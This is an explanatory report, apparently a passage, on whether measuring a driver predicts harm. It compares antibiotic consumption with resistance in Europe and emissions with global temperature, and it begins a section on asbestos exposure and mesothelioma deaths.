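A defined daily dose is the World Health Organization's assumed average daily dose of a drug for an adult taking it for its main purpose. Statisticians convert the amount of each drug into these doses, add them up, and divide by the population and the number of days. The EU consumed 18.9 doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 2025. If every patient took the standard dose, 1.9% of people were taking an antibiotic on an average day.

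The number of doses counted depends on the edition of the WHO's list of daily doses. When the WHO raised the daily dose of amoxicillin from 1 to 1.5 grams in 2019, the same tablets counted as a third fewer doses. Figures are comparable over time only if statisticians apply one edition of the list to every year. The European Centre for Disease Prevention and Control (ECDC) states in *Antimicrobial consumption in the EU/EEA (ESAC-Net)* (2025) that it used the 2025 edition for its 2024 figures.

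There are two common measures of resistance. The resistant share is the percentage of tested bacteria of one species that survive a given drug. The incidence is the number of resistant infections per 100,000 people, which ECDC's *Antimicrobial resistance in the EU/EEA (EARS-Net)* estimates for bloodstream infections. Either can change without the other. If a country has 80 *E. coli* bloodstream infections per 100,000 people and 15% are resistant, the incidence of resistant infections is 12 per 100,000. If an ageing population raises the total to 88 and the share stays at 15%, the incidence rises to 13.2. The share is closer to a measure of the stock of resistant bacteria, while the incidence measures harm.

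Both rely on a narrow sample. Libnanews' *Antibioresistance* notes that the European data come from bacteria found in blood and cerebrospinal fluid, so the most seriously ill patients are overrepresented, and the data do not directly show whether treatment worked. Death figures are even less directly based on laboratory results. The ECDC's figure of over 35,000 deaths in 2020 is an estimate.

Consumption and harm also occur largely in different places. About 90% of EU antibiotic consumption takes place outside hospitals, according to Libnanews. CIDRAP's *New data show antibiotic resistance, consumption climbing in Europe* reports that infections linked to health care make up 70% of Europe's health burden from resistance. A fall in total consumption may therefore be weak evidence of a fall in drug use on the wards where most of the harm occurs.

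The EU has set targets for both antibiotic consumption and resistant infections. The table's 2025 figures come from UA.News' *Antibiotic-resistant infections rose in the EU in 2025*. Most of the 2019 values are calculated from the published percentage changes. "Access" drugs are those the WHO recommends for routine infections because they are less likely to promote resistance.

| Indicator | 2019 | 2025 | Target for 2030 |
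|---|---|---|---|
| Daily doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day | 19.9 | 18.9 | 15.9 |
| Access drugs as a share of consumption | 61.1% | 62.5% | at least 65% |
| MRSA infections per 100,000 people | 5.6 | 4.56 | 4.79 |
| Cephalosporin-resistant *E. coli* infections per 100,000 | 10.4 | 12.13 | 9.38 |
| Carbapenem-resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections per 100,000 | 2.2 | 3.75 | 2.1 |

MRSA infections fell by 19%, *E. coli* infections rose by 16% and *K. pneumoniae* infections rose by 72%. Total antibiotic consumption alone could not have predicted all three changes.

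### How quickly resistance follows use in hospitals

The best evidence on timing comes from hospitals, where pharmacies record antibiotic use and laboratories record resistance every month. *Systematic review of time lag between antibiotic use and rise of resistant pathogens* (Poku, Cooper and colleagues, 2023) covers 28 studies that compared these records, most of them from single European hospitals, and one study that compared individual patients. In most of the 28, resistance followed use within six months.

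| Bacteria | Studies | Lag from use to resistance |
|---|---|---|
| *E. coli* | 5 | 0–6 months in four, 1–12 months in one |
| *Klebsiella* | 4 | 1–6 months in two, 0–1 year in two with yearly data |
| *Pseudomonas aeruginosa* | 10 | 0–2 months in six, 0–6 months in two, 0–2 quarters in two with quarterly data |
| *Staphylococcus aureus*, mostly MRSA | 8 | 0–7 months |
| Vancomycin-resistant enterococci | 2 | 1–6 months |
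| *Acinetobacter* | 3 | 1–4 months in two, 1 year in one with yearly data |

These lags probably look more consistent than they are. Researchers typically compared the two series at several lags and reported the one with the strongest association. Testing seven lags, from zero to six months, at the 5% significance level gives up to a 30% chance of finding a "significant" one by luck. Most studies gave a lag only where the association was significant, and Poku and colleagues did not assess publication bias. Some studies were also tiny, including one that covered an 11-bed intensive care unit for a year and a half.

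Studies of individual patients show faster effects. Poku and colleagues cite an earlier review by Costelloe and others, which found that resistance was strongest within a month of treatment and faded over the following 3 to 12 months. The lag may be longer across a whole hospital because resistant bacteria take time to spread from treated patients to others.

A lead time of a few months is useful only to someone who sees the consumption figures at once. The EU published its 2025 figures in November 2026, at least ten months after the last of those doses and at the same time as the infection figures. By then, any effect that takes two to four months had already happened. A hospital with its own monthly pharmacy records could act in time, but a health ministry that waits for the annual European report could not.

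### How a dynamic regression model works

Antibiotic use and resistance may both drift upward for years, and any two series that drift upward will be correlated, even if neither affects the other. Dynamic regression, which economists first used to study stock markets, reduces this problem. The model uses past resistance to predict present resistance, and then estimates how much past drug use adds to the prediction. A simple version with a three-month lag is

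R(t) = a + φ R(t−1) + β A(t−3) + e(t),

where R(t) is the resistant percentage in month t, A is use in daily doses per 1,000 patient-days, a is a constant and e is what the model leaves unexplained. The number φ is the share of last month's resistance that carries over, and β is the effect of one more dose.

Suppose φ is 0.9, β is 0.05, and use rises permanently by 10 doses. Resistance is then 0.5 percentage points higher after three months, 2.6 points higher after nine months and 3.6 points higher after fourteen. The increase eventually approaches 5 points, or 10 × β / (1 − φ). The lag in this model is three months, but half of the effect takes about nine months to appear. A short lag in such a study therefore shows when the effect begins, and much of the harm may still be to come.

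*Usefulness of dynamic regression time series models* (2023), a review of 28 hospital studies, reports a lag of two to four months between antibiotic use and resistance in most of them. The models explained 15–96% of the variation in resistance, though the review's abstract gives the lower figure as 19%. They explained 40–66% of the variation in resistance to fluoroquinolones, a drug family that includes ciprofloxacin, and 19–79% for carbapenems. For MRSA, models that combined several drug families explained 41–96%.

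Some of these percentages are high, but that may be weak evidence that antibiotic use affects resistance. In the example above, φ is 0.9, so last month's resistance alone would explain 81% of the variation (0.9²) even if drug use had no effect. A better test is to hide the final year of data, forecast it with and without the drug records, and compare the errors. Few of the studies tested prediction at all. The review describes the models' predictive capacity as apparently limited, particularly where resistance is rare, which is also where an early warning would be most useful.

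There are other reasons for caution. All 28 studies found at least one significant correlation, which suggests that studies finding none may have gone unpublished. Three quarters of them included samples from patients' first 48 hours in hospital, so they counted some infections that patients already had when they were admitted. The models left out the number of patients already carrying resistant bacteria, which affects how many other patients catch them.

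### Is there a safe level of use?

In a straight-line model, every extra dose is equally harmful. The model of selection above implies a threshold below which resistant strains become less common. López-Lozano and colleagues (2019), in *A nonlinear time-series analysis approach to identify thresholds in associations between population antibiotic use and rates of resistance*, looked for such thresholds in monthly data covering 6 to 25 years from five populations in France, Hungary, Spain and Northern Ireland. For several pairs of drug and bacterium, including pairs involving MRSA and *E. coli*, they found a minimum level of use above which resistance rose. Poku and colleagues' tables list lags of one to four months from this study.

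If antibiotic use affects resistance mainly above a threshold, the effect of a cut depends on where a hospital starts. Suppose the threshold is 100 doses per 1,000 patient-days. A hospital that goes from 160 to 130 cuts use by 19% and halves its excess over the threshold. A hospital that goes from 100 to 70 cuts use by 30% but should see little change in resistance. The useful indicator would be use above the threshold, much as the credit gap measures credit above its trend.

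Hospitals should not yet treat these thresholds as safe limits. They come from past data in particular places, and a statistical program that searches for a bend in a curve will often find one. López-Lozano and colleagues call for trials in which hospitals restrict a drug and observe the result. If a threshold depends on how much resistance slows a strain's growth, it will also fall when the bacteria evolve to stay resistant without growing more slowly.

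### When use falls and resistance stays

British doctors cut their prescriptions of sulphonamides, an old family of antibiotics, by 97% between 1991 and 1999. In *Persistence of sulphonamide resistance in Escherichia coli in the UK despite national prescribing restriction*, Enne and colleagues (2001) compared *E. coli* samples from a London hospital before and after the cut and found that the resistant share had risen from about 40% to 46%. The increase may be due to chance, but the cut had clearly not produced a fall in resistance within eight years.

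The most likely reason is that the resistance genes sat on plasmids alongside genes for resistance to other drugs that doctors still prescribed, so each course of those drugs also favoured bacteria resistant to sulphonamides. The genes may also have put the bacteria at very little disadvantage. In the stock equation, the inflow fell almost to zero, but the outflow was also very small.

This is compatible with the finding that resistance in individual patients fades within months, because a patient who stops treatment can pick up vulnerable bacteria again from food and other people. A country has no such outside supply if resistant strains are already common everywhere. Poku and colleagues note that nobody had yet reviewed the evidence on how long resistance takes to decline after hospitals reduce antibiotic use, so the time lags in their review apply only to increases.

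Sulphonamide resistance persisted after the restriction, but might have risen further without it. The study had no comparison group, so we can't tell from it whether the restriction helped.

### Differences between countries

Antibiotic consumption explains less of the difference in resistance between countries than the hospital studies might suggest. Collignon and colleagues (2018), in *Anthropological and socioeconomic factors contributing to global antimicrobial resistance*, compared *E. coli* resistance in 103 countries with consumption, income, education, governance and infrastructure. Better infrastructure and governance were associated with lower resistance, but consumption had no significant association with it. They concluded that the spread of resistant bacteria and genes matters more than antibiotic use, and that reducing use won't be enough to control resistance.

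In Europe, consumption looks more important. McSorley (2025), in *Analysis of European Surveillance of Antimicrobial Consumption/European Antimicrobial Resistance Surveillance Network Data*, compared antibiotic use with 14 kinds of resistance in five species across 29 countries over four years. McSorley measured total use and the use of 17 separate classes, averaged over two-year periods to allow for a lag. Total use was correlated with all 14 kinds of resistance, with coefficients from 0.39 for vancomycin-resistant enterococci to 0.67 for MRSA. Squaring these shows that total use on its own accounts for about 15% to 45% of the variation. When the model also included the separate classes, total use remained significant for only 7 of the 14, and MRSA was not one of them.

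The two findings can both be right. Sanitation varies much less within Europe than across the world, so any effect of antibiotic consumption is easier to detect there. But European countries that use many antibiotics may also have weaker infection control, which would exaggerate the correlation. Four years of data from 29 countries amount to far fewer than 116 independent observations, because a country with high resistance one year nearly always has it the next. With 18 measures of use and 14 kinds of resistance, there are 252 possible correlations, and about 13 would pass a 5% significance test by chance if use and resistance were unrelated.

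Changes within countries are a stricter test. Antibiotic consumption in Greece fell by a quarter, from 34.2 doses per 1,000 inhabitants per day in 2017–18 to 25.8 in 2020–21. Yet McSorley's *Correction* (2026), which redefined his groups of countries, lists Greece among eight where at least two kinds of resistance, in at least two species, had increased. The pandemic distorts the comparison, because prescribing outside hospitals fell sharply then for reasons unrelated to policy. The eight countries also began with much higher resistance than the seven where it was stable or falling, so a country's past resistance may matter more than a few years' change in consumption.

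### What total consumption leaves out

Antibiotics differ greatly in how strongly they promote resistance, and so do bacteria in how readily they acquire it. About 80 years of penicillin use has led to very different outcomes in different bacteria. Resistant *Staphylococcus aureus* soon became dominant in hospitals, resistance in the bacteria that cause pneumonia took decades to emerge, and *Streptococcus pyogenes*, a common cause of sore throats, is only now showing the first signs of it.

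Use of one antibiotic can drive resistance to another. McSorley notes that MRSA has been more closely associated with third-generation cephalosporins than with the penicillins designed to treat *Staphylococcus*. In his own analysis, use of those cephalosporins was strongly correlated with all 14 kinds of resistance and was rising in seven of the eight countries with high or rising resistance. Use of amoxicillin and similar penicillins, when he tested it alone, did not correlate positively with any kind of resistance.

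Tetracycline use had weak negative correlations with most kinds of resistance. McSorley suggests that doctors who prescribe tetracyclines are avoiding drugs that select more strongly for resistance, and he doesn't conclude that tetracyclines themselves reduce it. The benefit depends on which drug the tetracycline replaces, so an analyst who read the correlation as cause and effect might wrongly recommend more tetracycline for everyone.

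The mix of antibiotics can worsen even as total consumption falls. *El ECDC insta a actuar para proteger eficiencia de antibióticos* (ABC Color, 2026) reports that Spain reduced its consumption by 8.2% between 2019 and 2025, but the share of Access drugs fell slightly. Resistant *E. coli* bloodstream infections rose by 76% and resistant *K. pneumoniae* infections by 67%. The small change in the mix can hardly explain such large increases. Resistant strains must also have spread between patients, unless hospitals had become better at finding and reporting them.

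The mix of drugs doesn't explain the rise for the EU as a whole either. Consumption of the riskier drugs, those outside the Access group, fell from 7.7 doses in 2019 (38.9% of 19.9) to 7.1 in 2025 (37.5% of 18.9). Total consumption fell too, yet two kinds of resistant infection became more common. Even this division is too coarse for *K. pneumoniae*, because hospitals use such small amounts of carbapenems that doubling them would hardly change the national total.

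### Which measure suits which decision

Consumption is the better basis for a government's targets because prescribing can change within a year, while resistance may take decades to respond. According to *Mapping nationally adopted targets for antimicrobial consumption*, the EU's 20% reduction is divided into national cuts of 3% to 27%, depending on how much each country used in 2019. The cuts are not based on any threshold for resistance. They show how much effort each country has promised, and consumption figures show whether it is making that effort. To reach 15.9 doses by 2030, the EU would need to reduce consumption by about 3.4% a year from 2025, but it managed less than 1% a year between 2019 and 2025.

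A target for total consumption alone can lower the share of Access drugs, because the easiest courses to cut are often unnecessary ones of amoxicillin, which is an Access drug. If a country uses 20 doses, of which 12.4 are Access drugs, and cuts 2 of the Access doses, its total falls by 10% and its Access share falls from 62% to 58%. This is a good reason to set a separate target for the Access share, as the EU does.

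A doctor treating a seriously ill patient has to choose a drug before knowing whether the bacteria resist it, because laboratory results take a day or more. For this decision, the doctor needs the share of bacteria that are resistant, based on recent local data, rather than figures on antibiotic consumption. If 20% of the *E. coli* in the hospital's recent blood samples resist cephalosporins, about one in five patients with an *E. coli* infection would get an ineffective first treatment if given a cephalosporin. The incidence of resistant infections is better for comparing the burden of disease between years, since it also reflects how many infections there are.

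Hospitals also need resistance figures to find spread that prescribing does not explain. If resistance to a drug rises on a ward where use of that drug and related drugs has not increased, patients are probably passing the bacteria to one another. The remedy is then hand hygiene, isolation and cleaning, and restricting the drug would do little. If use and resistance rise together, restricting the drug is a reasonable first step, but the hospital should still look for transmission, since an outbreak can increase the use of strong antibiotics.

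For some resistant bacteria, hospitals can measure the stock of carriers directly by swabbing patients who have no symptoms. This screening finds carriers before they fall ill, a warning that prescription data and blood samples cannot provide. CIDRAP reports that ECDC officials want hospitals to do more screening and have more room to isolate carriers. Screening takes staff time, and many carriers never develop an infection, but isolating them can still protect nearby patients.

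## Do emissions or temperature show a change in global warming first?

Emissions show a change first. Researchers can estimate a year's carbon dioxide emissions from fuel before the year is over, whereas the effect of even halving emissions would take about 25 years to stand out from natural variation in global temperature. Scientists still need the temperature record because it reflects influences that fuel statistics omit and shows how strongly the climate responds to them.

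Two other measures come between emissions and temperature. They are the concentration of carbon dioxide in the air and the Earth's energy imbalance, which is the rate at which the planet gains heat. The emissions figure in the table is a projection for 2026. The other values come from *Indicators of Global Climate Change 2025* (Forster, Walsh and colleagues, 2026), an annual update of the measures used in reports by the IPCC, the United Nations' climate science panel.

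| Measure | Latest value | How soon a cut in emissions shows | Main noise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Carbon dioxide from fossil fuels | 38.2 billion tonnes (2026) | Within the year | Revisions, economic shocks |
| Carbon dioxide in the air | 425.6 parts per million (2025) | A few years | Varying uptake by forests and oceans |
| Energy imbalance | 1.04 watts per square metre (2006–2025) | A decade or more | Clouds, gaps in ocean data |
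| Surface temperature above the 1850–1900 average | 1.39 °C (2025) | Decades | El Niño, volcanic eruptions |

### Emissions and concentration

Statisticians estimate fossil fuel emissions by multiplying the coal, oil and gas that countries burn by the carbon in each fuel. The Global Carbon Budget, an annual count by an international team, projects that these emissions will fall by 0.4% in 2026, which would be the first fall since 2020 (The Straits Times, *Fossil fuel emissions fall due to Iran war, renewables*, 2026). High oil prices after the closure of the Strait of Hormuz caused part of the projected fall, and solar panels, wind farms and electric cars also contributed.

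A 0.4% fall in fossil emissions is weak evidence of a turning point. UNN's *Global CO₂ emissions from fossil fuels reached a record 38.1 billion tons* (2025) gives the team's first estimate for 2025. If the 2026 figure of 38.2 billion tonnes is 0.4% lower than the 2025 figure, the team must now put 2025 at about 38.35 billion, so its revision was larger than the fall. Total emissions, which include those from clearing and burning forests, are rising from 42.8 billion tonnes in 2025 to 43.3 billion in 2026, partly because drought has led to peat fires in South-east Asia. The margin of error is 8% for fossil emissions and 70% for land use. Much of that error is the same every year, so the trend is more reliable than the level.

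Glen Peters says in Plumer's *The Iran War Unexpectedly Drove Down Carbon Emissions This Year* (2026) that a one-year drop in emissions is a peak only if structural change drives it. The ten-year average is better evidence than a single year's change. Total emissions grew by 0.3% a year in 2016–25, compared with 1.7% a year in 2006–15, according to Carbon Brief's *Cited 10 November* (2026).

Emissions figures also depend on what governments agree to count. For 2023, national reports to the United Nations add up to 45.7 billion tonnes of greenhouse gases, measured in carbon dioxide equivalent, while Forster and colleagues' main estimate is 56.3 billion. Most of the gap arises because countries subtract the carbon that managed forests absorb, including through extra growth caused by higher carbon dioxide concentrations. Countries also tend to report less methane than scientists infer from measurements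 of the air.

The concentration of carbon dioxide can be used to check these accounts because it is measured independently of them. It is also far more precise, with a margin of error of 0.4 parts per million, or 0.1%. It rose by 15.6 parts per million between 2019 and 2025, about 2.6 a year. One part per million is about 7.8 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide, so yearly emissions of 42 billion tonnes would have raised the concentration by about 5.4 parts per million a year if all the gas had stayed in the air. Forests and oceans absorbed about half of it.

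The amount of carbon dioxide that land and oceans absorb varies with the weather, which makes small emissions cuts hard to detect in the atmospheric concentration. A 5% cut would slow the yearly rise by at most 0.27 parts per million, while natural variation from year to year can be around 1 part per million. If emissions kept falling by 5% every year, the concentration after five years would be roughly 3 parts per million lower than with constant emissions, a difference several times the measurement error.

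### The energy imbalance

The Earth gains heat when it absorbs more energy from the sun than it radiates into space. The difference, in watts per square metre of the planet's surface, is the energy imbalance. In a simple form,

N = F − λT,

where N is the imbalance, F is the forcing (the extra heating that greenhouse gases and other influences cause), T is the warming so far, and λ is the extra heat that the planet sheds per degree of warming. When gases accumulate, F rises first, so the imbalance grows before the surface has had time to warm.

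About 91% of the surplus heat goes into the ocean, so scientists can estimate the imbalance from ocean temperatures at different depths. Satellites also track the radiation entering and leaving the atmosphere. Forster and colleagues find that the imbalance rose from 0.40 watts per square metre in 1976–1995 to 1.04 in 2006–2025.

Movement of heat within the climate system affects the imbalance less than it affects surface temperature. During an El Niño, the warm phase of a recurring pattern in the tropical Pacific, the ocean releases heat into the air, so the surface warms quickly even if the planet as a whole has not gained more heat. The imbalance also measures some harm directly, because water expands as it warms and raises the sea level.

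The imbalance is hard to measure, though. Since 2001 it has grown by 0.30 watts per square metre per decade in ocean data and by 0.44 in satellite data. Both values have margins of error of about 0.1, so the difference may be due to chance. Space agencies are also retiring the satellites, and Forster and colleagues warn that the record may be interrupted.

### Surface temperature

Human influence currently raises the surface temperature by about 0.027 °C a year, and natural variation is several times larger. The global average fell by 0.12 °C, from 1.51 °C above the 1850–1900 level in 2024 to 1.39 °C in 2025, a year of record fossil emissions. The temperature in 2024 was 0.15 °C above the level that Forster and colleagues attribute to human activity, which equals more than five years of human-caused warming.

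Even the ranking of years can depend on the dataset. Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gives 2026 a 67% chance of being the warmest year on record in an average of six datasets. The chance is as high as 97% in one of the six and below 20% in another.

It is also hard to tell when warming crossed a temperature limit. The definitions in the IPCC's recent reports depend partly on temperatures after the crossing, so nobody can fully apply them until years later.

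### Warming per tonne and the carbon budget

Cumulative emissions of carbon dioxide, the total since industrialisation began, predict warming well because warming rises almost in a straight line with them. The IPCC's central estimate is 0.45 °C of warming for every 1,000 billion tonnes. A tonne emitted in 1970 and one emitted today therefore add about the same amount to long-term warming. At 42 billion tonnes a year, carbon dioxide alone adds about 0.019 °C a year.

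The line is straight because several effects roughly cancel. Each extra tonne traps a little less heat than the one before, since the gas already absorbs much of the radiation it can, but the ocean and forests also take up a smaller share of each tonne. The ocean absorbs heat and carbon (PCIC, 2015). Its uptake of heat holds back warming at first and then weakens, which would raise the temperature, while its uptake of carbon keeps lowering the concentration. For the same reason, the surface would probably warm little further if emissions stopped, although other committed harm, such as sea-level rise, would continue.

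Because of this relationship, scientists can calculate a remaining carbon budget, the amount of carbon dioxide that people can still emit before warming passes a given limit:

budget = (limit − warming so far − future warming from other gases) / warming per tonne − emissions already made − feedbacks.

Forster and colleagues estimate how much more CO2 people can emit before warming reaches 1.5 °C. They start from human-caused warming of 1.24 °C, the average for 2016–2025, and allow 0.10 °C for other gases and falling air pollution, which leaves 0.16 °C. At 0.45 °C per 1,000 billion tonnes of CO2, that allows 356 billion tonnes from the middle of that period. People had emitted 213 billion tonnes of this by the end of 2025, and feedbacks such as thawing permafrost take up another 7 billion, leaving 136 billion. The published figure is 130 billion, probably because it was calculated from unrounded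 inputs. At 42 billion tonnes a year, it would last a little more than three years from the start of 2026.

The remaining carbon budget is much less certain than the linear relationship between cumulative emissions and warming used to calculate it. An error of 0.01 °C in the estimate of warming so far changes the budget by 22 billion tonnes, or half a year of emissions. A budget of 130 billion tonnes gives an even chance of staying below 1.5 °C, but a two-thirds chance requires a budget of only 80 billion. Depending on how far emissions of other gases are cut, the budget could be about 200 billion tonnes larger or smaller. The Global Carbon Budget team's estimate in November 2026 was 150 billion tonnes, higher than the earlier figure even though most of another year's emissions had been added.

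The remaining carbon budget shrank by 370 billion tonnes between the IPCC's estimate for 2020 and the latest one. Emissions account for about 250 billion tonnes of that, and the rest comes from revised science and higher measured temperatures. A government that tracked only emissions would have missed about a third of the change.

### From a tonne of carbon dioxide to its peak warming

A single emission of carbon dioxide warms the planet fairly soon. *Maximum warming occurs about one decade after carbon dioxide emission* (Ricke and Caldeira, 2014) combined results from carbon-cycle and climate models and found a median of 10.1 years between an emission and its maximum warming, with a 90% range of 6.6 to 30.7 years. Warming grows as the ocean heats up, but the gas slowly leaves the air, which reduces the warming. These effects balance after about ten years (*CO2 warming effects felt just a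 decade after being emitted*, 2014).

The warming does not fade soon after it reaches its maximum. In Climate Central (2014), the atmospheric scientist Pieter Tans describes it as "more like a step" than a peak. The delay before the maximum depends on the amount emitted. In simulations, a very large emission can take many decades or even centuries to have its full effect, though most of the warming still comes early.

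People who cut emissions now would therefore avoid some warming within their lifetimes, but the avoided warming would be harder to see in the temperature record. The table compares constant emissions of 42 billion tonnes a year with emissions that start at that level and fall by 5% every year. It assumes 0.45 °C of warming per 1,000 billion tonnes and ignores the ten-year delay, so the early temperature differences are slightly too large.

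| Years of cuts | Yearly emissions (billion tonnes) | Change from constant emissions | Total avoided (billion tonnes) | Warming avoided |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.9 | −5% | 2 | 0.001 °C |
| 5 | 32.5 | −23% | 29 | 0.01 °C |
| 10 | 25.1 | −40% | 100 | 0.04 °C |
| 20 | 15.1 | −64% | 328 | 0.15 °C |
| 30 | 9.0 | −79% | 633 | 0.28 °C |

After ten years, emissions would be 40% lower, which would be easy to detect. But the temperature difference would be less than a third of what natural variability added to the global temperature in 2024.

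### How many years does it take to detect a trend?

Weatherhead, Reinsel and colleagues (1998), in *Factors affecting the detection of trends*, derived a formula for this wait. Let σ be the standard deviation of the monthly noise, φ the correlation between one month's noise and the next, and ω the trend per year. The uncertainty in a trend estimated from n years of data is approximately

σ × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ)) / n^(3/2).

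The usual test accepts a trend as real when the estimate is more than two standard deviations from zero. To pass this test 90% of the time, the true trend must be about 3.3 standard deviations in size, where the extra 1.3 allows for bad luck in the noise. Solving for n gives

n = [3.3 × σ / |ω| × √((1 + φ) / (1 − φ))]^(2/3).

The time needed to detect a temperature trend is proportional to the ratio of the noise to the trend, raised to the power 2/3. A trend half as large therefore takes 59% longer to detect. Noise that persists from month to month also delays detection, because a run of warm months can look like a trend.

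Now suppose the world halved its emissions at once and kept them there. Carbon dioxide would add about 0.0095 °C less each year than before, and that slowdown is the trend to detect. Plausible values for global temperature are σ = 0.12 °C and φ = 0.8, which makes the square root equal to 3. Then

n = (3.3 × 0.12 / 0.0095 × 3)^(2/3) = 125^(2/3) = 25 years.

The calculation is optimistic because it treats the earlier rate of warming as known exactly, although Forster and colleagues put it between 0.2 and 0.4 °C per decade. It also assumes that noise fades within months, while the effects of El Niño can last for more than a year. Weatherhead and colleagues add that a sudden shift in the data, such as when a new instrument replaces an old one, can lengthen the wait to detect a change by 50% or more. A gap in the satellite record of the energy imbalance could therefore keep slowing detection long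 after new satellites were in orbit.

### Detecting the effect of emission cuts

Results from climate models are similar. *Delayed detection of climate mitigation benefits* compares a path of strong emission cuts with two higher-emission paths. The difference became clear in global temperature a median of about 25 to 30 years after the paths separated.

Samset, Fuglestvedt and Lund (2020), in *Delayed emergence of a global temperature response after emission mitigation*, examined how soon cuts to each kind of emission, taken separately, would measurably change global temperature compared with a path of moderate emissions. They concluded that even strong, sustained cuts could take decades to do so. Cutting carbon dioxide offered the best chance of an early signal and lasting benefits, but only if the cuts were very large.

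Schleussner, a scientist at the research institute Climate Analytics, replied that the study was timely but didn't fully support all its conclusions, and questioned how it defined a discernible response. The definition affects how long detection takes. In the raw temperature record, a slowdown is discernible only once it exceeds the natural swings. Removing the estimated effect of El Niño and volcanoes first reduces σ, and halving σ would shorten the 25 years in the example to about 16.

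Estimates of human-caused warming change smoothly from year to year and would probably show a slowdown earlier than raw temperatures. But one of the three methods that Forster and colleagues combine uses estimates of forcing along with observed temperatures, and the other two use model simulations. Part of any early slowdown in the combined estimate would therefore come from the emissions data and the models, so it would not be independent proof that emissions cuts had worked.

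The long wait is a political problem as well as a statistical one. In Scientific American's *Slash CO2, Then Wait—and Wait—for Temperatures to Drop*, Lund worries that people could lose motivation if they don't see quick results. For the first two decades, a government should judge its policies by emissions and then by the atmospheric concentration, and treat yearly temperatures as almost no evidence either way.

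### What temperature adds

Emissions can forecast warming only if someone already knows the warming per tonne, and the temperature record is one of the main sources for that number. It also helps to estimate climate sensitivity, the eventual warming from a doubling of carbon dioxide. Rearranging the equation for the energy imbalance gives

sensitivity = 3.9 × T / (F − N),

where 3.9 watts per square metre is the forcing from a doubling. With warming of 1.37 °C, forcing of 3.10 and an imbalance of about 1.2, the result is 2.8 °C. This is a rough estimate, and it may be too low if the regions that have warmed least so far catch up later.

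The uncertainty comes mainly from aerosols, tiny particles from burning fuel and forests that cool the planet by reflecting sunlight and brightening clouds. Forster and colleagues estimate their present effect at −0.96 watts per square metre, with a range of −0.40 to −1.58. Total forcing could therefore be as low as 2.35, which would make the sensitivity 4.6 °C, or as high as 3.83, which would make it 2.0 °C. A planet with high sensitivity and strong aerosol cooling could have warmed as much as one with low sensitivity and weak cooling, but it would warm much more as the air became cleaner.

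Carbon dioxide emissions figures don't include the cooling effect of aerosols. Greenhouse gases alone would have warmed the planet by more than 1.6 °C by 2025, but aerosols and other human influences have offset about a quarter of a degree of that. In 2020, new rules on sulphur in ship fuel cut shipping's sulphur dioxide emissions from 10.4 to 2.0 million tonnes. This made the air healthier, but the resulting loss of aerosols added to warming. Carbon dioxide emissions fell the same year because of the pandemic, so an analyst tracking only those emissions would have seen only the change that reduces warming.

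Fuel statistics also miss the effect of climate change on greenhouse gas levels. UNN reports that climate change has weakened the uptake of carbon by land and oceans, which accounts for 8% of the rise in the carbon dioxide concentration since 1960. Warmer wetlands also release more methane. Their annual emissions were probably higher in the 2010s than in the decade before, by the equivalent of 0.16 to 0.20 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide. These amounts are small compared with human emissions, but no country's fuel accounts would show an increase in them.

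### Is the recent record warmth a warning?

Scientists disagree about whether the unusual warmth of 2023 and 2024 shows that global warming has accelerated beyond what emissions would suggest. James Hansen and colleagues have argued since 2023 that cleaner air has exposed warming that aerosols had hidden, and that the climate is more sensitive than the IPCC's central estimate. Others attribute more of the recent warmth to natural variation.

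Falling sulphur emissions have added about 0.1 watts per square metre of forcing since 2020. At the present ratio of warming to forcing, that is about 0.04 °C of warming, far less than the excess of 0.15 °C in 2024. The energy imbalance also jumped in 2023 and 2024. An El Niño that only moved heat from the ocean to the air would not explain that jump, and researchers are still looking for the cause. One possible cause is a decline in low clouds, which reflect sunlight. If warming is thinning the clouds, the climate is more sensitive than anyone could tell from the fuel figures alone. The effect should level off once the pollution has gone if cleaner air is responsible.

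The temperature in 2025 supports the more cautious view. It was almost exactly at the level of human-caused warming, and Forster and colleagues estimate that a year that warm had about a one in four chance, given the state of the Pacific and Atlantic. They put the rate of human-caused warming at 0.27 °C per decade, unchanged from the previous update. That is faster than the rate of about 0.2 °C per decade in the IPCC's last assessment, and they attribute most of the acceleration since the 2000s to falling aerosol pollution.

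Temperatures over the next two years will be a poor guide to changes in long-term warming. A record El Niño is developing, and Hausfather projects that 2027 will be about 1.7 °C above pre-industrial levels, while human-caused warming should reach only about 1.42 °C by then. The 0.28 °C difference equals ten years of warming at the present rate, and it would appear a year after fossil emissions dipped. Climate policy would seem to fail badly in 2027 and perhaps recover in 2028 if it were judged by yearly temperatures, though policy would have little to do with either change.

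Temperatures after the El Niño has faded will be more informative. If they return to about 1.5 °C by 2029, natural variation will explain most of the excess. If they stay well above that and the energy imbalance remains high, scientists will probably have to raise their estimates of warming so far, warming per tonne of CO2, or both. Each 0.1 °C added to the estimate of warming so far would cut the remaining carbon budgets by about 220 billion tonnes, more than five years of emissions at the present rate.

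## When does measuring the driver fail to predict the harm?

An input indicator fails to predict harm when the harm depends on something the indicator doesn't count. Scientists may misunderstand how the driver causes harm, or count only part of it. A more dangerous form may replace the one they count, or each unit may start to do more harm. British forecasts of asbestos deaths became more accurate once statisticians modelled exposure, but in the United States, opioid deaths more than tripled while opioid prescribing more than halved. Scientists measuring ozone and the gases that destroy it twice found damage or emissions that calculations from reported production had missed.

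### Asbestos: how dose and time determine the deaths

Mesothelioma is a cancer of the lining of the lungs or abdomen, and most patients die within a year of diagnosis. Because asbestos causes nearly all cases, the disease is a good test of whether exposure to a driver can predict deaths.

Peto, Seidman and Selikoff (1982), in *Mesothelioma mortality in asbestos workers*, worked out how the risk grows from the records of 17,800 North American insulation workers. They found that the yearly death rate among men first exposed t years ago was about

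death rate = b × t^3.2,

where b depends on the type of fibre and the amount of dust. For men first employed between 1922 and 1946, the formula gives 2.3 deaths per 1,000 men a year after 30 years, and almost 6 after 40. The death rate depended on the time since first exposure and not on the worker's age. A man who started at 20 had a lifetime risk of about 15%, but one who started at 50 under similar conditions had a risk below 1%, because he would probably die of something else first. The exponent is uncertain, since any value from 2.5 to 4 fits the data, and the lifetime risk for the younger man would then be between 12% and 19%.

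A country's exposure continues for decades, so a national model has to add up the effect of each past year. Tan, Warren and colleagues (2010), in *Projection of mesothelioma mortality in Britain using Bayesian methods*, use a model whose core is

death rate in year T ∝ Σ D(s) × (T − s − 10)^k,

where D(s) is the average exposure in year s, the sum covers all years more than ten years before T, and k is about 2.4. They also allow for the age at which men met asbestos, for the number still alive, and for about one case per million men a year that asbestos does not cause. In this model, a single year's exposure adds about five times as much to a survivor's death rate after 50 years as after 30.

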